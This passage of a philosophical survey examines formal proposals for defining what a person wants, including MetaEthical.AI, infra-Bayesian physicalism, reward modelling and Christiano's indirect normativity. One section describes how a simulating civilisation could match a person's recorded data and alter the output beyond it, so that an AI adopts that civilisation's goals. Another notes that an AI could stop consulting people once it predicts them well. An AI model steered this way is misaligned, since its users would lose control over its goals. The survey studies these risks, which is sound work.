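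Ku had already rejected the idea that only microscopic physical states are real. Ku holds that a physical state that plays the right role *is* a belief or a desire, and draws on Chalmers and Dennett to help specify the role. This answers part of the worry. The demon may not need the concept of desire, but it could still work out which decision algorithm scores highest for a given brain. Anyone else who used the same criteria would get the same answer, just as anyone would find the 60-bit rule in the toy example shorter than the 200-bit list.

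The question still matters when we ask how much detail a description should keep. A full account of the student's brain includes the temperature of each neuron, which no set of beliefs and desires will reproduce. A shorter account loses some detail, and whether the loss matters depends on what somebody wants the account for. *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World* develops a formal theory of this trade-off for the causal models people use. In that theory, the best balance between compression and information depends on how valuable the information is to a particular agent in a particular context. A surgeon, a teacher and the student's friend would each keep different details. Ku's criteria have to fix one balance for everyone, and physics doesn't determine which one it should be.

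The commenter proposed that we stop looking for preferences in the brain and treat them as part of our model of the person, which an AI could build from all sorts of evidence about people. Ku agreed that a practical AI would have to guess from such evidence, but thought it should have an accurate concept of what it was guessing. Without one, we couldn't say whether a guess about the student was wrong or just different from somebody else's.

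### Revising values by the person's own standards

The decision algorithm describes what a person values now, including values she would reject on reflection. Ku therefore looks for higher-order preferences, which concern what to value or how to decide. The student might think that she shouldn't let fear of her father's disapproval determine how much an exam matters. Her rational utility function is the one her brain would arrive at if it followed such standards better.

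Ku first tried to extract the standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for that. The later version simulates all the ways the person could continue from her present state, and combines the utility functions she would end up with. A continuation counts for more if it satisfies her higher-order standards well, if it is likely, and if it preserves what Ku calls agential identity, meaning that her values haven't changed for unrelated reasons. The simplest way to combine the three factors is to multiply them.

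| How the student might go on | Meets her standards | Agential identity | Likelihood | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it over and decides exams matter less | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 | 45% |
| She carries on as before | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 55% |
| A head injury leaves her indifferent to exams | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | Under 1% |

With these invented numbers, reflection has almost as much influence as carrying on, although it is only half as likely. The approach resembles coherent extrapolated volition, but Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists improvements such as greater knowledge and better self-control in advance, while Ku tries to derive the standard of improvement from each person's brain.

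One reader of the outline asked how to tell a distortion from a genuine value, since the same trait may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Distortions seem to account for much of what makes people unique, so removing the distortions might leave everyone with the same values.

Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. Noise, biases and mere associations will probably count as distortions, but the definition doesn't list them. Ku also doesn't expect everyone to converge. Humans' standards should overlap because of their shared evolution, but they will also differ. Even a shared standard can give different results if it takes account of each person's starting point.

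This is a better answer than a list of biases, because it lets the student keep an eccentric taste that doesn't violate her own standards. But it depends on finding those standards, which are themselves part of the decision algorithm. Suppose she wishes she worried less about exams. That could be a standard for revising her values, or just a desire for a quieter evening. A continuation in which she stops worrying is an improvement if the wish is a standard, but may be a distortion if it is only a desire. The ambiguity between wants and mistakes therefore also arises when identifying her standards, and the proposal again has to use charity to resolve it.

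Another reader raised the case of people whose social circles reward them for never reconsidering their moral views. Ku regards such status games as one more bias, and would follow only correct reasoning from a person's fundamental standards. Ku therefore objects to Paul Christiano's alternative of simulating a whole person's deliberation, biases included. Ku's approach works for somebody whose stubbornness conflicts with a deeper commitment, such as to the truth. If refusing to reconsider *is* her deepest standard, the definition seems to require the AI to respect it. Ku suspects that most people's standards amount to reflective equilibrium, a state in which general principles and judgements about particular cases support each other, but the theory doesn't assume this.

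### Combining people's preferences

Before combining people's utility functions, Ku replaces each person's internal symbols with the things they refer to, so that the student's preferences and her brother's can be about the same exam. Ku then uses a social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one ranking, to find something like their centre of gravity.

A reader noticed that this produced only an order of outcomes, and asked how the AI would choose between the median outcome and a 50% chance of either the best or the worst. The student, for example, ranks passing without pain first, passing in pain second and failing in pain last. That ranking doesn't determine whether she prefers passing in pain to an even gamble on the other two. If the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, she prefers passing in pain when its utility is 0.9, but prefers the gamble when it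 is 0.4.

Ku conceded the point and said that the preferences would have to cover lotteries as well as outcomes. This is the right fix for one person, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can then be used to assign numerical utilities if her preferences meet its conditions. The fix doesn't provide a common unit for comparing her utilities with anyone else's.

The same reader objected that the compromise depends on how we divide up outcomes, because treating two outcomes as the same changes the distances between people's rankings. Suppose we measure distance by counting the pairs of outcomes that two people rank in opposite orders. The student prefers studying to a concert and her brother prefers the concert, so they disagree about one pair. If we list the concert twice, once for each of two seats that are equally good to both of them, they disagree about two pairs. Ku replied that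 the initial version takes the list of outcomes as given, perhaps from an oracle or from the AI's model of the world.

Peter Eckersley raises a more general problem for any such rule. Ethicists have proved several impossibility theorems, which appear to show that no formal definition of a good outcome for a population can respect all of our strong ethical intuitions. Ku would have to choose which intuitions to violate, and people's brains may not determine that choice unless their higher-order standards agree on it.

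### Computability and progress

One reader of the code expected to find functions that nobody knows how to compute, such as one that maps each brain to its rational values. Ku knew of only one such function, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No program can calculate this for every object, because it would have to determine which shorter programs will eventually produce the object and which will run forever. Ku suggests using a finite approximation. This would be harmless when one algorithm is much shorter than the alternatives, but when two are nearly equal in length, the choice of approximation could determine which values the AI attributes to a person.

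Ku thinks the rest is computable in principle, but that the amount of computation required is "super-duper exponentially exponential". The method involves computing how a brain would respond to every possible input. Even 300 neurons that are each either on or off have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The program is also hard to check because it needs so much computation. In 2019 about 42% of its procedures had an automated test, and Ku said these were mostly the easier ones. Ku expected the remaining bugs to be minor. Early attempts to write the code had exposed philosophical gaps, Ku reported, while later ones exposed mostly technical details. This shift is some evidence that the definition is complete, but a program can run without errors and still define the wrong thing.

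Ku called the 2019 version an initial prototype. The 2021 talk, which included questions from Armstrong, focused on the ideas behind it. A July 2026 copy of Ku's forum page lists no later post about the project. Ku has described the work as a scaffold whose individual parts other people could replace. Someone who distrusts charity, for example, could try a different criterion and keep the rest of the code.

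## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the programs a universe runs

MetaEthical.AI starts with a causal model of the world and searches for the beliefs and desires that best fit a brain in it. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, starts a step earlier by defining what it means for a universe to run a program. Kosoy had argued in 2014 for an operator that takes an agent and returns its utility function, and the theory includes a new version of that operator.

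In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained to Filan in plain words that a universe runs a program if the universe would look different depending on what the program outputs. We can treat the student as a program that takes in everything she has seen and done so far and returns her next action. The universe runs this program on the input "burnt hand, exam today, pill on offer" if the output "leave it" would leave the pill on the table and the output "take it" would put it in her stomach.

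Kosoy and Appel wanted a theory for an AI that is part of the world it reasons about. In the usual theory, an AI's hypotheses predict its own observations, so it needs both the laws of physics and very complicated rules for translating particles into pixels. If somebody throws a towel over its camera, such an AI may also take seriously the strange idea that physics changes whenever every pixel is black, because that event is simple to describe in pixels. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent has hypotheses about the whole universe and searches each one for places where its own program is running.

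### Beliefs without a single probability

The theory needs a way to represent an agent that has no idea how likely something is. Suppose an agent sees one bit a day. It has some good hypotheses about the bits on even days but knows nothing about those on odd days. It could assume that the odd bits are 50:50, but Kosoy told Filan that if they follow some other pattern, the agent may fail to learn the pattern on even days too.

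Infra-Bayesianism, an earlier theory by Kosoy and Appel, lets an agent keep a set of probability distributions and judge each option by its worst expected result across the set. This suits an agent that is part of the universe it models, because the agent can't hold a complete model of something larger than itself.

A hypothesis then has two parts, a set Φ of possible physical states or histories of the universe and a set Γ of what Kosoy and Appel call computational universes. Each computational universe lists an output for every program, and nearly all of these lists are wrong. Programs that never stop get an output too, which is harmless because nobody could ever check it. The agent's belief, Θ, covers both parts at once. For example, it may include the claim that whatever number a calculator displays is the true output of the program it runs.

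### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes Θ and adds a third item, α, the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If the output of 7 × 9 is 63 in every universe in α, something in the physical world has determined the answer. Perhaps somebody used a calculator, or laid 63 tiles in seven rows of nine. If the output is 63 in some of these universes and 42 in others, nothing physical depends on the answer.

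Formally, Θ is a set of weightings, which are like probability distributions except that the weights may add up to less than 1. The set includes all mixtures of its members, and all weightings that are smaller everywhere than one of its members. Write y for a list of outputs and x for a physical state. A weighting θ over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

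1. θ(y, α, x) is above 0 only if y is in α.
2. For every function s that turns lists of outputs into lists of outputs, the weighting θ′ belongs to Θ, where

θ′(y′, x) = Σ θ(y, α, x), summed over all y and α such that s(y) = y′ and y′ is in α

Under the first condition, the physical facts can't rule out the true outputs. Under the second, if we change the outputs in any way that doesn't contradict α and leave the physical world as it is, the agent must still consider the result possible.

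### One program and one lamp

The smallest example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a universe that contains only a lamp. The agent has no idea which output is correct.

Suppose the lamp is on if the program outputs 1 and off if it outputs 0. If the program outputs 1 and the lamp is on, the physical facts can't leave both outputs open. α would then be {0, 1}, and changing the output to 0 would give "output 0, lamp on", which the agent considers impossible, so the second condition would fail. With α = {1}, we discard the same change because it contradicts α, so the condition holds and the program is definitely running.

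Now suppose the lamp is off whatever the output. With α = {0, 1}, the agent considers the result possible whichever way we change the output, so the program need not be running. But α = {1} also passes, so the transform doesn't determine whether the program is running.

The lamp might also depend partly on the output. Suppose it comes on 20% of the time if the output is 0 and 90% if the output is 1. The two cases overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so the probability that the program isn't running can be at most 0.3.

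| Chance that the lamp is on if the output is 0 | Chance that the lamp is on if the output is 1 | Highest probability that the program isn't running |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.3 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 |

The lowest probability that the program isn't running is 0 in every row, because the transform never rules out that a program runs.

This would not work with ordinary probabilities. Suppose the agent believes that each output has a probability of exactly 50% and that the lamp is always off. If we put all the weight on α = {0, 1} and change every output to 0, "output 0, lamp off" gets a weight of 100%. The agent's belief allows only 50%, so the condition fails. No weighting that adds up to 100% can put any weight on {0, 1}, so the program counts as running even though the lamp doesn't depend on its output. The same happens if the agent is certain of the output. The agent can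 ask what the world would look like if a program's output were different only if it has no prior opinion about how likely each output is.

### Rocks, gates and records

This gives a fairly good answer to Putnam's rock argument. Suppose someone claims that a rock warming in the sun runs a program that tests whether some huge number is prime. On any sensible hypothesis, the rock reaches 13 degrees at noon whether the program outputs "yes" or "no". Putnam's mapping would have to change with the output, but the rock wouldn't, so we have no reason to say that the rock runs the program.

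A sceptic could propose a hypothesis on which the rock's temperature depends on the program. Kosoy told Filan that an agent should start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses and use evidence to learn which programs affect which physical events. The sceptic's hypothesis has to add a connection between rock and program that ordinary physics doesn't need to predict the temperature. The connection is also testable, because if it existed, we could find out whether the number is prime by reading a thermometer. This improves on saying that complicated mappings don't count, because it treats the mapping as a claim about the world that can be false.

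Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, the gate that computes AND under one labelling and OR under the other is running both programs. Each program's output can be worked out from the other's, so if the gate's voltage depends on one output, it also depends on the other. The same goes for a program that calculates the value of each option and one that calculates its cost. So the theory needs no fact about which computation a system *really* performs, but something else has to determine which of the running programs matters to the student.

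Infra-Bayesian physicalism also counts more things as running a program than Chalmers's account does. A complete written record of the student's brain activity that morning would have been different if her program's outputs had been different, so the theory treats the record, like the brain, as evidence that the program ran. Chalmers would say that the record lacks the right causal structure. Kosoy and Appel define something closer to the universe containing a program's answer than to a machine working that answer out.

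Their definition also depends on Θ, which is an agent's belief. Any mathematical fact that a hypothesis takes for granted counts as physically settled, so two agents with different hypotheses may disagree about which programs are running. Kosoy and Appel suggest that learning can resolve such disagreements. An agent that has learned a fact is part of the universe, so the universe now contains that fact, and anyone who knows what the agent learned should agree. This does not work for facts that agents merely assume. Kosoy told Filan that it might be possible to prove that such agents reach agreement, but this was a conjecture.

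### Assigning a utility function

Once we know which programs are running, we need to find out what one of them wants. Kosoy's 2014 formula picked the goal at which an agent beats the largest share of random agents. The 2021 theory turns this into a score. Let G be the agent's program, and let a loss function L say how bad each outcome is, so that a low loss is good. Then

g = −log₂ (probability that a random policy has a loss at least as low as G's policy)

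Policies are drawn at random from a distribution that favours simple ones. If one in 1,024 does at least as well as G, the score g is 10 bits. Kosoy and Appel called g the agent's intelligence relative to a given goal.

Kosoy later used the score in PreDCA, a proposal for an AI that works out who its user is and what the user wants. The AI looks for programs that could have prevented it from being switched on, tries to identify the user among them, and assigns utility functions to the user with weights given by

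weight of U ∝ 2^(g − K(U))

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates U. A goal gets a high weight if it is short and the person pursues it well. This supplies the preference for simple functions that Kosoy had said in 2014 might be necessary.

Suppose again that the student wrongly believes the pill will make her drowsy, and that describing her whole policy takes about 400 bits. The other figures below are also invented.

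| What she might want | K(U) | g | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief and passing | 60 | 200 | 140 |
| Relief and passing, but no pills before exams | 75 | 220 | 145 |
| To do exactly what she does | 405 | 400 | −5 |
| Pain and failing | 60 | 0 | −60 |

The formula handles the trivial utility function well. Hardly any random policy matches hers exactly, so g is very large, but describing the function takes as many bits as describing the policy, and the two cancel out. The formula also rules out the sign-reversed goal, because nearly any random policy would better achieve pain and failure. This assumes that people are competent at getting what they want, which is much the same assumption as Ku's charity.

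The top two rows show how the formula can go wrong. The student's mistake about the label makes her slightly worse at getting relief. If we add "no pills before exams" to her goals, her behavior no longer counts as a mistake and her score rises by 20 bits, while the goal becomes only 15 bits longer. The formula therefore gives the wrong goal 32 times the weight of the right one. If the extra clause had taken 25 bits, the right goal would have had the greater weight by the same factor. Whether the AI treats a habitual mistake as a preference depends on how briefly the mistake can be described, which has little to do with whether the student would want it corrected.

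The score also depends on a choice of prior, because a policy's expected loss depends on which universes are likely. The 2021 definition takes this prior as given instead of deriving it from the beliefs in the student's brain. If she acts sensibly on beliefs that differ from the prior, she will look incompetent or seem to want something else.

Another difficulty is that many programs are running where she sits. One is the program we would naturally identify with her, and another is identical except that it would refuse even a harmless pill. If the two obviously agree on every input she actually receives, then whenever the universe runs one on those inputs, it also runs the other. Their policies still differ, so their utility functions could differ too. We might prefer the shorter program, but the bridge transform doesn't include that preference. Chalmers's strong conditionals would help,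 because they cover what her brain would do with inputs it never receives.

### What the preferences are about

A utility function in this theory depends only on which programs are running and what they output. This gives an unusual account of what the symbols in somebody's head refer to. In 2014 Kosoy proposed decoding any universe into a Game of Life grid to find the gliders that an agent cares about. In the later theory, a history of the grid is real if the universe runs the program that calculates it. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines diamond, and wants the universe to run that theory's calculations for a history with many diamonds in it. Two definitions of diamond that agree in our universe may disagree in others, and somebody has to choose one. Kosoy and Appel think human preferences are similar, but with a "theory of people" in the brain instead of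 a theory of physics.

One advantage is that every agent's preferences are about the same things, so we can say exactly what it means for an AI and its user to have the same utility function. The disadvantage is that a simulation of a thing counts as the thing. Filan asked about a quantum universe containing a simulated classical one, and a classical universe containing a simulated quantum one. Kosoy agreed that an agent's preferences can't really distinguish between the two. If the student wants to pass a real exam and considers a simulated pass worthless, there may be no way to express what she wants in this theory.

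### Whether such an agent can mind pain

If pain is a computation, a preference against pain is a preference that certain programs not run. In the 2021 version of the theory, no agent can act on such a preference, because running more programs can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle.

The restriction follows from the lamp example. The transform never rules out that a program is running, and the agent judges each option by its worst case. If the agent assigns negative value to a program running, the worst case always includes it running, so no action can improve the worst case. Kosoy told Filan that even our best physics might leave out finer details that encode many suffering people, and this kind of agent never dismisses that possibility.

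To see how this affects a person's preferences, suppose one program is the student in pain and another is the student enjoying relief. The agent acts as if the loss in each case were the largest loss in any case where at least the same programs are running.

| What is running | Loss by ordinary standards | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Only the pain | 10 | 10 |
| Only the relief | 0 | 5 |
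| Both | 5 | 5 |

Stopping the pain always reduces the loss by 5 by ordinary standards, but it makes no difference by the standards the agent acts on. The agent will still hand the student a pill, because it wants the relief program to run, but it won't do anything merely to stop the pain. It also considers destroying everything at least as bad as any amount of torture, and it can never object to creating an extra universe, however horrible.

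Kosoy and Appel found this odd, since people can easily imagine a world that is worse than nothing. They considered several explanations. People may not be perfect physicalists, because there was no selection pressure to make them so. The theory may contain a mistake. People who seem to prefer death to suffering may not be certain that death is the end. Or perhaps we should accept the principle. The explanation about death seems weak, because someone who wishes a stranger's agony had never happened isn't relying on a belief about the afterlife.

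They also argued that an AI with this restriction might do little harm in practice. It would choose badly if its only options were destruction and something worse, but it would face that choice only after something else had gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, of which only the best would count. Usually it would have no reason to, but an AI that served two people might give each of them a world, and one person's world might include atrocities against the other. Even if such cases are rare, the restriction is a serious failure in a proposal meant to state how bad a pain is.

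### Removing the restriction

A 2025 revision of the theory, whose mathematics is also Kosoy's, removes the monotonicity principle by replacing the bridge transform with the conservative bridge transform, which keeps only the weightings in which as little as possible is running, given the agent's belief. It then adds back every change of outputs that the sets α allow, along with mixtures of the results.

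When the lamp ignores the program, the original transform allows both α = {0, 1} and α = {1}. The conservative transform drops α = {1}, because α = {0, 1} also fits the belief and has less computation running. So the program is not running. An agent can then believe that switching off a simulation ends the pain in it, and can prefer to do so. It can also conclude that Putnam's rock does not run the program, not only that it need not.

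Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 and called it cheap. They objected that it breaks a useful property of the original transform, that learning more can only narrow down the answer. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a program's output, and the lamp is always off. Under the conservative transform, the agent concludes that the program isn't running. If it then becomes certain that the output is 1, while the lamp stays off, it concludes that the program *is* running. The agent has gone from one certainty to the opposite one by gaining information. Under the original transform, it would have gone from "maybe" to "yes".

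One could defend the reversal on the grounds that learning a program's output usually requires something to calculate it, but an agent can also adopt a hypothesis that happens to include the answer. A similar problem arises when the agent adopts a more detailed description of the world. There may be no sign of a program in a description of people and furniture, even though there is in a description of atoms. Under the conservative transform, the program would not count as running until the agent considers atoms.

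Losing this property is probably acceptable for describing human preferences. We similarly assume that there is no agony hidden in a table until somebody gives us a reason to think otherwise. The loss is a bigger problem for the mathematics, because Kosoy and Appel expected it to interfere with proofs that an agent can learn.

The revision also suggests how an AI could avoid causing pain when it reasons about pain. If the AI simulates the student's burn in full detail to predict what she will do, it runs the program it wants to prevent. But it can conclude that burns hurt without such a simulation, so an AI that wants to prevent pain would use rougher methods. Too much caution might stop it from learning things it needs to know, and the 2025 version suggests that an exception may be necessary, such as one for calculations on a single trusted computer.

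### Counting copies

The theory records whether a program runs, not how many times, so two computers running exactly the same simulation of a burnt hand count as one pain. Filan asked why, and Kosoy replied that nobody can say in general what counts as two copies. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies, but it is unclear whether the same is true of two servers side by side, or of one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. It is also unclear whether a computer with thicker wires contains more of the AI it runs.

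This answer avoids some hard questions about how to weight physical systems, such as whether a computer could multiply a pain by running a short program billions of times. Similarly, a record of the student's brain activity adds no pain to her morning, because the program has already run. But a billion simulated people who suffer in exactly the same way count as one, while if each simulation starts with a different number in the corner of its visual field, they are a billion different programs and all of them can count. It is hard to believe that such a small change matters so much. Real people never have exactly the same experiences, so the problem is less pressing for them than for software.

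In the original theory, when a selfish agent had several copies with different experiences, only the best-off copy could affect its loss. The 2025 revision permits other rules, such as giving weight to the copies that suffer.

### What nobody has proved

Kosoy told Filan that the 2021 work had proved no bounds on how much an agent of this kind would lose while learning about its universe. Kosoy expected simple bounds to be provable. For example, if a harmless experiment could reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. In 2025 the lack of a learning theory was still the biggest gap. Kosoy and Appel also left open how to define preferences about physical things, such as diamonds and presumably people, when the relevant physics is random. How much computation the theory needs depends on the prior, and with the most general priors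 no computer could carry out the computation.

Since then, the theory has mainly been applied to quantum mechanics, which is a reasonable test because brains are made of quantum matter. Kosoy told Filan that preliminary work pointed to a universe with a single outcome for each measurement, without the branching worlds of some interpretations. But *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* analyzed a simple agent with a memory tape and found that the universe can run the agent on several incompatible histories, so the theory resembles a many-worlds interpretation. Its probabilities also differ from, but are related to, those of the standard Copenhagen interpretation, on which a measurement has one random outcome. If an observation is very unlikely under standard physics, the probability that no copy of the agent makes it can be close to 1.

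The original transform caused a problem in the same work because it never rules anything out. The highest probability that some copy of the agent sees a given history is always 1, because the physical world might contain such a copy at a finer level of detail. The analysis therefore had to use the probability that no copy sees that history.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also questions the definition of the transform. The second condition considers every way of changing the outputs of programs, including ways unrelated to how the programs work, and the article says this "doesn't feel fully principled". Its results might still hold under a different definition. Researchers would like a list of reasonable requirements that only one bridge transform can meet, but they don't have such a list. The two existing versions already differ on which programs a universe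 runs.

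## What value learning needs from an account of the brain

Defining exactly what a person wants, as MetaEthical.AI and infra-Bayesian physicalism both aim to do, requires specifying which computations count as hers. Most approaches to value learning need less than that. The table sorts them by how much designers would have to know about the brain.

| What the AI learns from | What designers need to know about the brain | What they lose if a brain has no single correct program |
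|---|---|---|
| People's demonstrations and ratings | Nothing | Nothing |
| What a simulated person concludes after long reflection | Which inputs produce which outputs | Little, once somebody decides how to record inputs and outputs |
| Recorded brain signals | Which signals go with approval or reward | Little, if behaviour shows how to read the signals |
| A person's mental models | What her internal states represent, and which of them she treats as good | A unique answer |
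| Her complete decision algorithm | Which computation her brain performs | The definition itself, unless further criteria pick one computation |

### How language models get their values

Developers usually train a language model in stages, which Donoso (2026) outlines in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The model first learns to predict a vast amount of text. Developers then train it on selected examples of good answers, and finally adjust it to people's preferences, typically by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, also list verifiable outcomes as a source of training signals. For example, a computer can check whether a model's code passes a test.

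To learn from people's preferences, developers train a reward model, a network that scores answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews this work as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, because developers have to construct the reward from human data. A common formula is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73% of the time. This is noisy rationality again, with the noise level set to 1. The formula treats the rater as if she had a utility function over answers, but the method works whether or not her brain contains anything of the kind. Developers can test the scores against new ratings without looking inside anybody's head.

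None of these steps relies on a utility function in the brain, so indeterminacy in what the brain computes would not affect them. The difficulty of separating wants from mistakes does. Suppose the student works as a rater and believes that every painkiller causes drowsiness. She will prefer answers that warn people not to take one before an exam, and the reward model will learn to favour her mistake. Adding raters helps only if they don't share the belief.

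Wiliński and colleagues propose learning an explicit reward from expert demonstrations alone. Their method trains a simple classifier to tell the experts' answers from the model's own, using a few features of each answer. This makes the reward easier to inspect, and a single model can learn to suit different audiences. But if an expert were wrong about painkillers, the learned reward would still include the error.

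### A person as a black box

Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI a procedure for working out its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered a mathematical version, which works roughly like this:

1. Record what one person's brain receives and what it sends out in many situations.
2. Define the person as the simplest program that reproduces these records.
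3. Describe a favourable environment, also in mathematical terms, where this program can think for as long as it likes with powerful computers to help.
4. Let U be whatever utility function the program finally settles on.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses a similar idea for a single possible world w:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

U, like a distant digit of pi, is exactly defined even if nobody ever runs the simulation. The AI would act on an estimate of U.

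This approach avoids most of the problems about computation because it uses only the brain's inputs and outputs. Any two programs that respond identically to every input yield the same utility function, whether we describe their parts as AND gates or OR gates. Somebody has to choose which nerve signals count as inputs and outputs and how to write them down, but other people can follow the same convention.

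The approach also leaves it to the person to separate her wants from her mistakes. With a good library and a few centuries, the student would presumably find out that the pill was harmless. We still have to make the normative assumption that what she would conclude after this reflection is what she wants, but this is weaker than Ku's assumptions. In the discussion of *25 min talk on MetaEthical.AI with questions from Stuart*, a commenter preferred Christiano's design because it was more agnostic about metaethics.

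A more serious difficulty is that the records are finite, so many programs reproduce them, and the simplest may not be a model of the student. Christiano (2011) had raised this problem in *Hazards for formal specifications*. Suppose that a description of her brain takes a trillion bits, but that the laws of physics, the initial state of the universe and the location of her head take only 10,000. If the universe is deterministic, a program could match the records by calculating the universe's whole history and outputting what happens at that location. This program would be far shorter than a description of her brain, but it would only give what she actually saw and did, not what she would write after centuries in an imaginary library.

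A short program could also describe a universe in which another civilisation has enormous computing power. If that civilisation realised that somebody would define a person this way, it could simulate the student, match every record, and change the output where the records end. The AI would then adopt the civilisation's goals. Collecting more records would expose a crude or damaged model of her brain, because such a model predicts badly, but it wouldn't expose this program, because the civilisation would deliberately match those records too.

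Even a program that really is a model of the student requires choices about what to include. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) uses hunger as an example. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But our capacity to be hungry also seems to be part of why we care about other people's suffering. Similarly, a simulated student who couldn't feel pain might think more clearly about her burn but stop seeing why it mattered. Designers would also have to decide how long she should reflect, and over centuries a small difference in the setup could lead to very different conclusions. The essay argues that these seemingly technical decisions are ethical ones.

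Christiano thought the 2012 definition was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

### Brain signals as evidence

Other researchers would use measurements of the brain without trying to define a whole person. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, assess several ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's loss and reward functions, the quantities that its learning processes work to reduce or increase. They consider three methods:

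- Train artificial networks on different tasks and see which networks develop internal patterns like the brain's.
- Use the link between the brain's reward systems and reinforcement learning to infer what the brain treats as rewarding.
- Catalogue drives that evolved long ago, and build them into artificial agents or simulate agents that have them.

Reward functions appeal to some researchers because designers could transfer one to a machine without copying any neurons. These researchers give the example of an AI that makes paperclips and would turn the whole world into paperclips if it could. An agent with drives like hunger, which weaken as they are satisfied, would get less and less reward from making more paperclips.

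Because human motivation also leads to wars, Mineault and colleagues would copy only the useful reward functions and discard those behind aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. This seems sensible, but designers would need some other source of values to choose between them, since nothing in a reward function shows whether it should be kept. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) treats brains and artificial agents alike as systems that learn values, and considers which values they *ought* to learn a separate question.

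The first method has worked best for the senses and movement. Mineault and colleagues report that other regions are still hard to understand, and that even good models often explain only a small share of the relevant variation in neural activity. This is discouraging, because much of the evidence on value and desire comes from those regions.

Later work has made some progress in mice. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the animals' spontaneous behaviour and compared them with dopamine recordings. Earlier research had shown that a simulated agent with dopamine as its reward switched between behaviours much as real mice do, so a good method ought to recover something similar to dopamine. The new method estimates both the average reward and how rewards vary, and it allows that variation to be skewed. It matched the spread of dopamine levels better than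 an established method did.

Researchers can seldom check an inferred reward against a physical signal, so this is a useful test. However, the method allowed for lopsided rewards because earlier studies had found that pattern in dopamine, so the match is partly due to prior knowledge. Dopamine also seems to have more to do with wanting and learning than with liking, so a method that recovered the dopamine signal perfectly might still be wrong about what is good for the mouse.

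Donoso proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", which would add recordings of brain activity to the usual training data. Donoso argues that everything a person says or does originates in her brain, but only a fraction of her brain activity shows up in her words and actions. A recording might therefore contain information about her values that her ratings leave out. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, presents this as a theory and says that such training remains largely unexplored for high-level mental functions.

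If the student rated an AI's answers in a scanner, the scan might show that she disliked an answer she approved out of politeness. It is less likely to show that her belief about painkillers is false, because a brain can represent a false belief the same way as a true one.

The indeterminacy of computation is a minor problem here. If a signal rises when the student rejects an answer, a training program will give it a negative weight, whether we call the signal a high penalty or a low value. But the program learns these weights from her ratings, so her systematic errors can also affect how it interprets her brain signals.

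More data can also create a new danger. In some proposed designs, an AI defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want. Such an AI might stop asking the student once it had learned to predict her very accurately.

### Preferences in mental models

Armstrong, who helped to prove that behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes, went on to propose a way to construct a utility function for one person. He starts with partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, within somebody's mental model of the world. "I'd rather my hand hurt less" is an example. The proposal has four main steps:

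1. Find the person's partial preferences and how strong each one is. The AI would rely on what Armstrong calls one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that don't lead her through a long argument, because a long conversation could create preferences she didn't have before.
2. Group similar preferences together and extend them to situations she hasn't considered.
3. Put them on a common scale and add them up.
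4. Adjust their weights to reflect her preferences about her own preferences.

Suppose the student's preference for relief from the burn has a weight of 3, and her preference for looking tough has a weight of 4. Taking a harmless pill then scores 3 − 4 = −1, so she shouldn't take it. If she also wishes she cared less about looking tough, and this wish reduces the second weight to 1, taking the pill scores 3 − 1 = 2, so she should take it. Her fear of drowsiness doesn't count against a harmless pill, because the synthesis keeps her preference for staying alert but drops her false belief that the pill would make her drowsy.

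Armstrong wants to construct a human utility function, though he doesn't claim that people already have one. He wants one because he expects it to stay stable if the AI modifies itself, and because it can easily be moved from one agent or situation to another. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. The exercise suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

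Unlike Christiano's design, this one needs an interpretation of brain activity. The AI has to learn which patterns represent the student's hand, the pill and the exam. Armstrong suggests checking which internal variables predict which things in the world. If a pattern reliably predicts the temperature of her hand, it may well represent that temperature. He warns that somebody could choose a complicated internal variable just because it fits. The same problem arises in neural networks when researchers allow any map.

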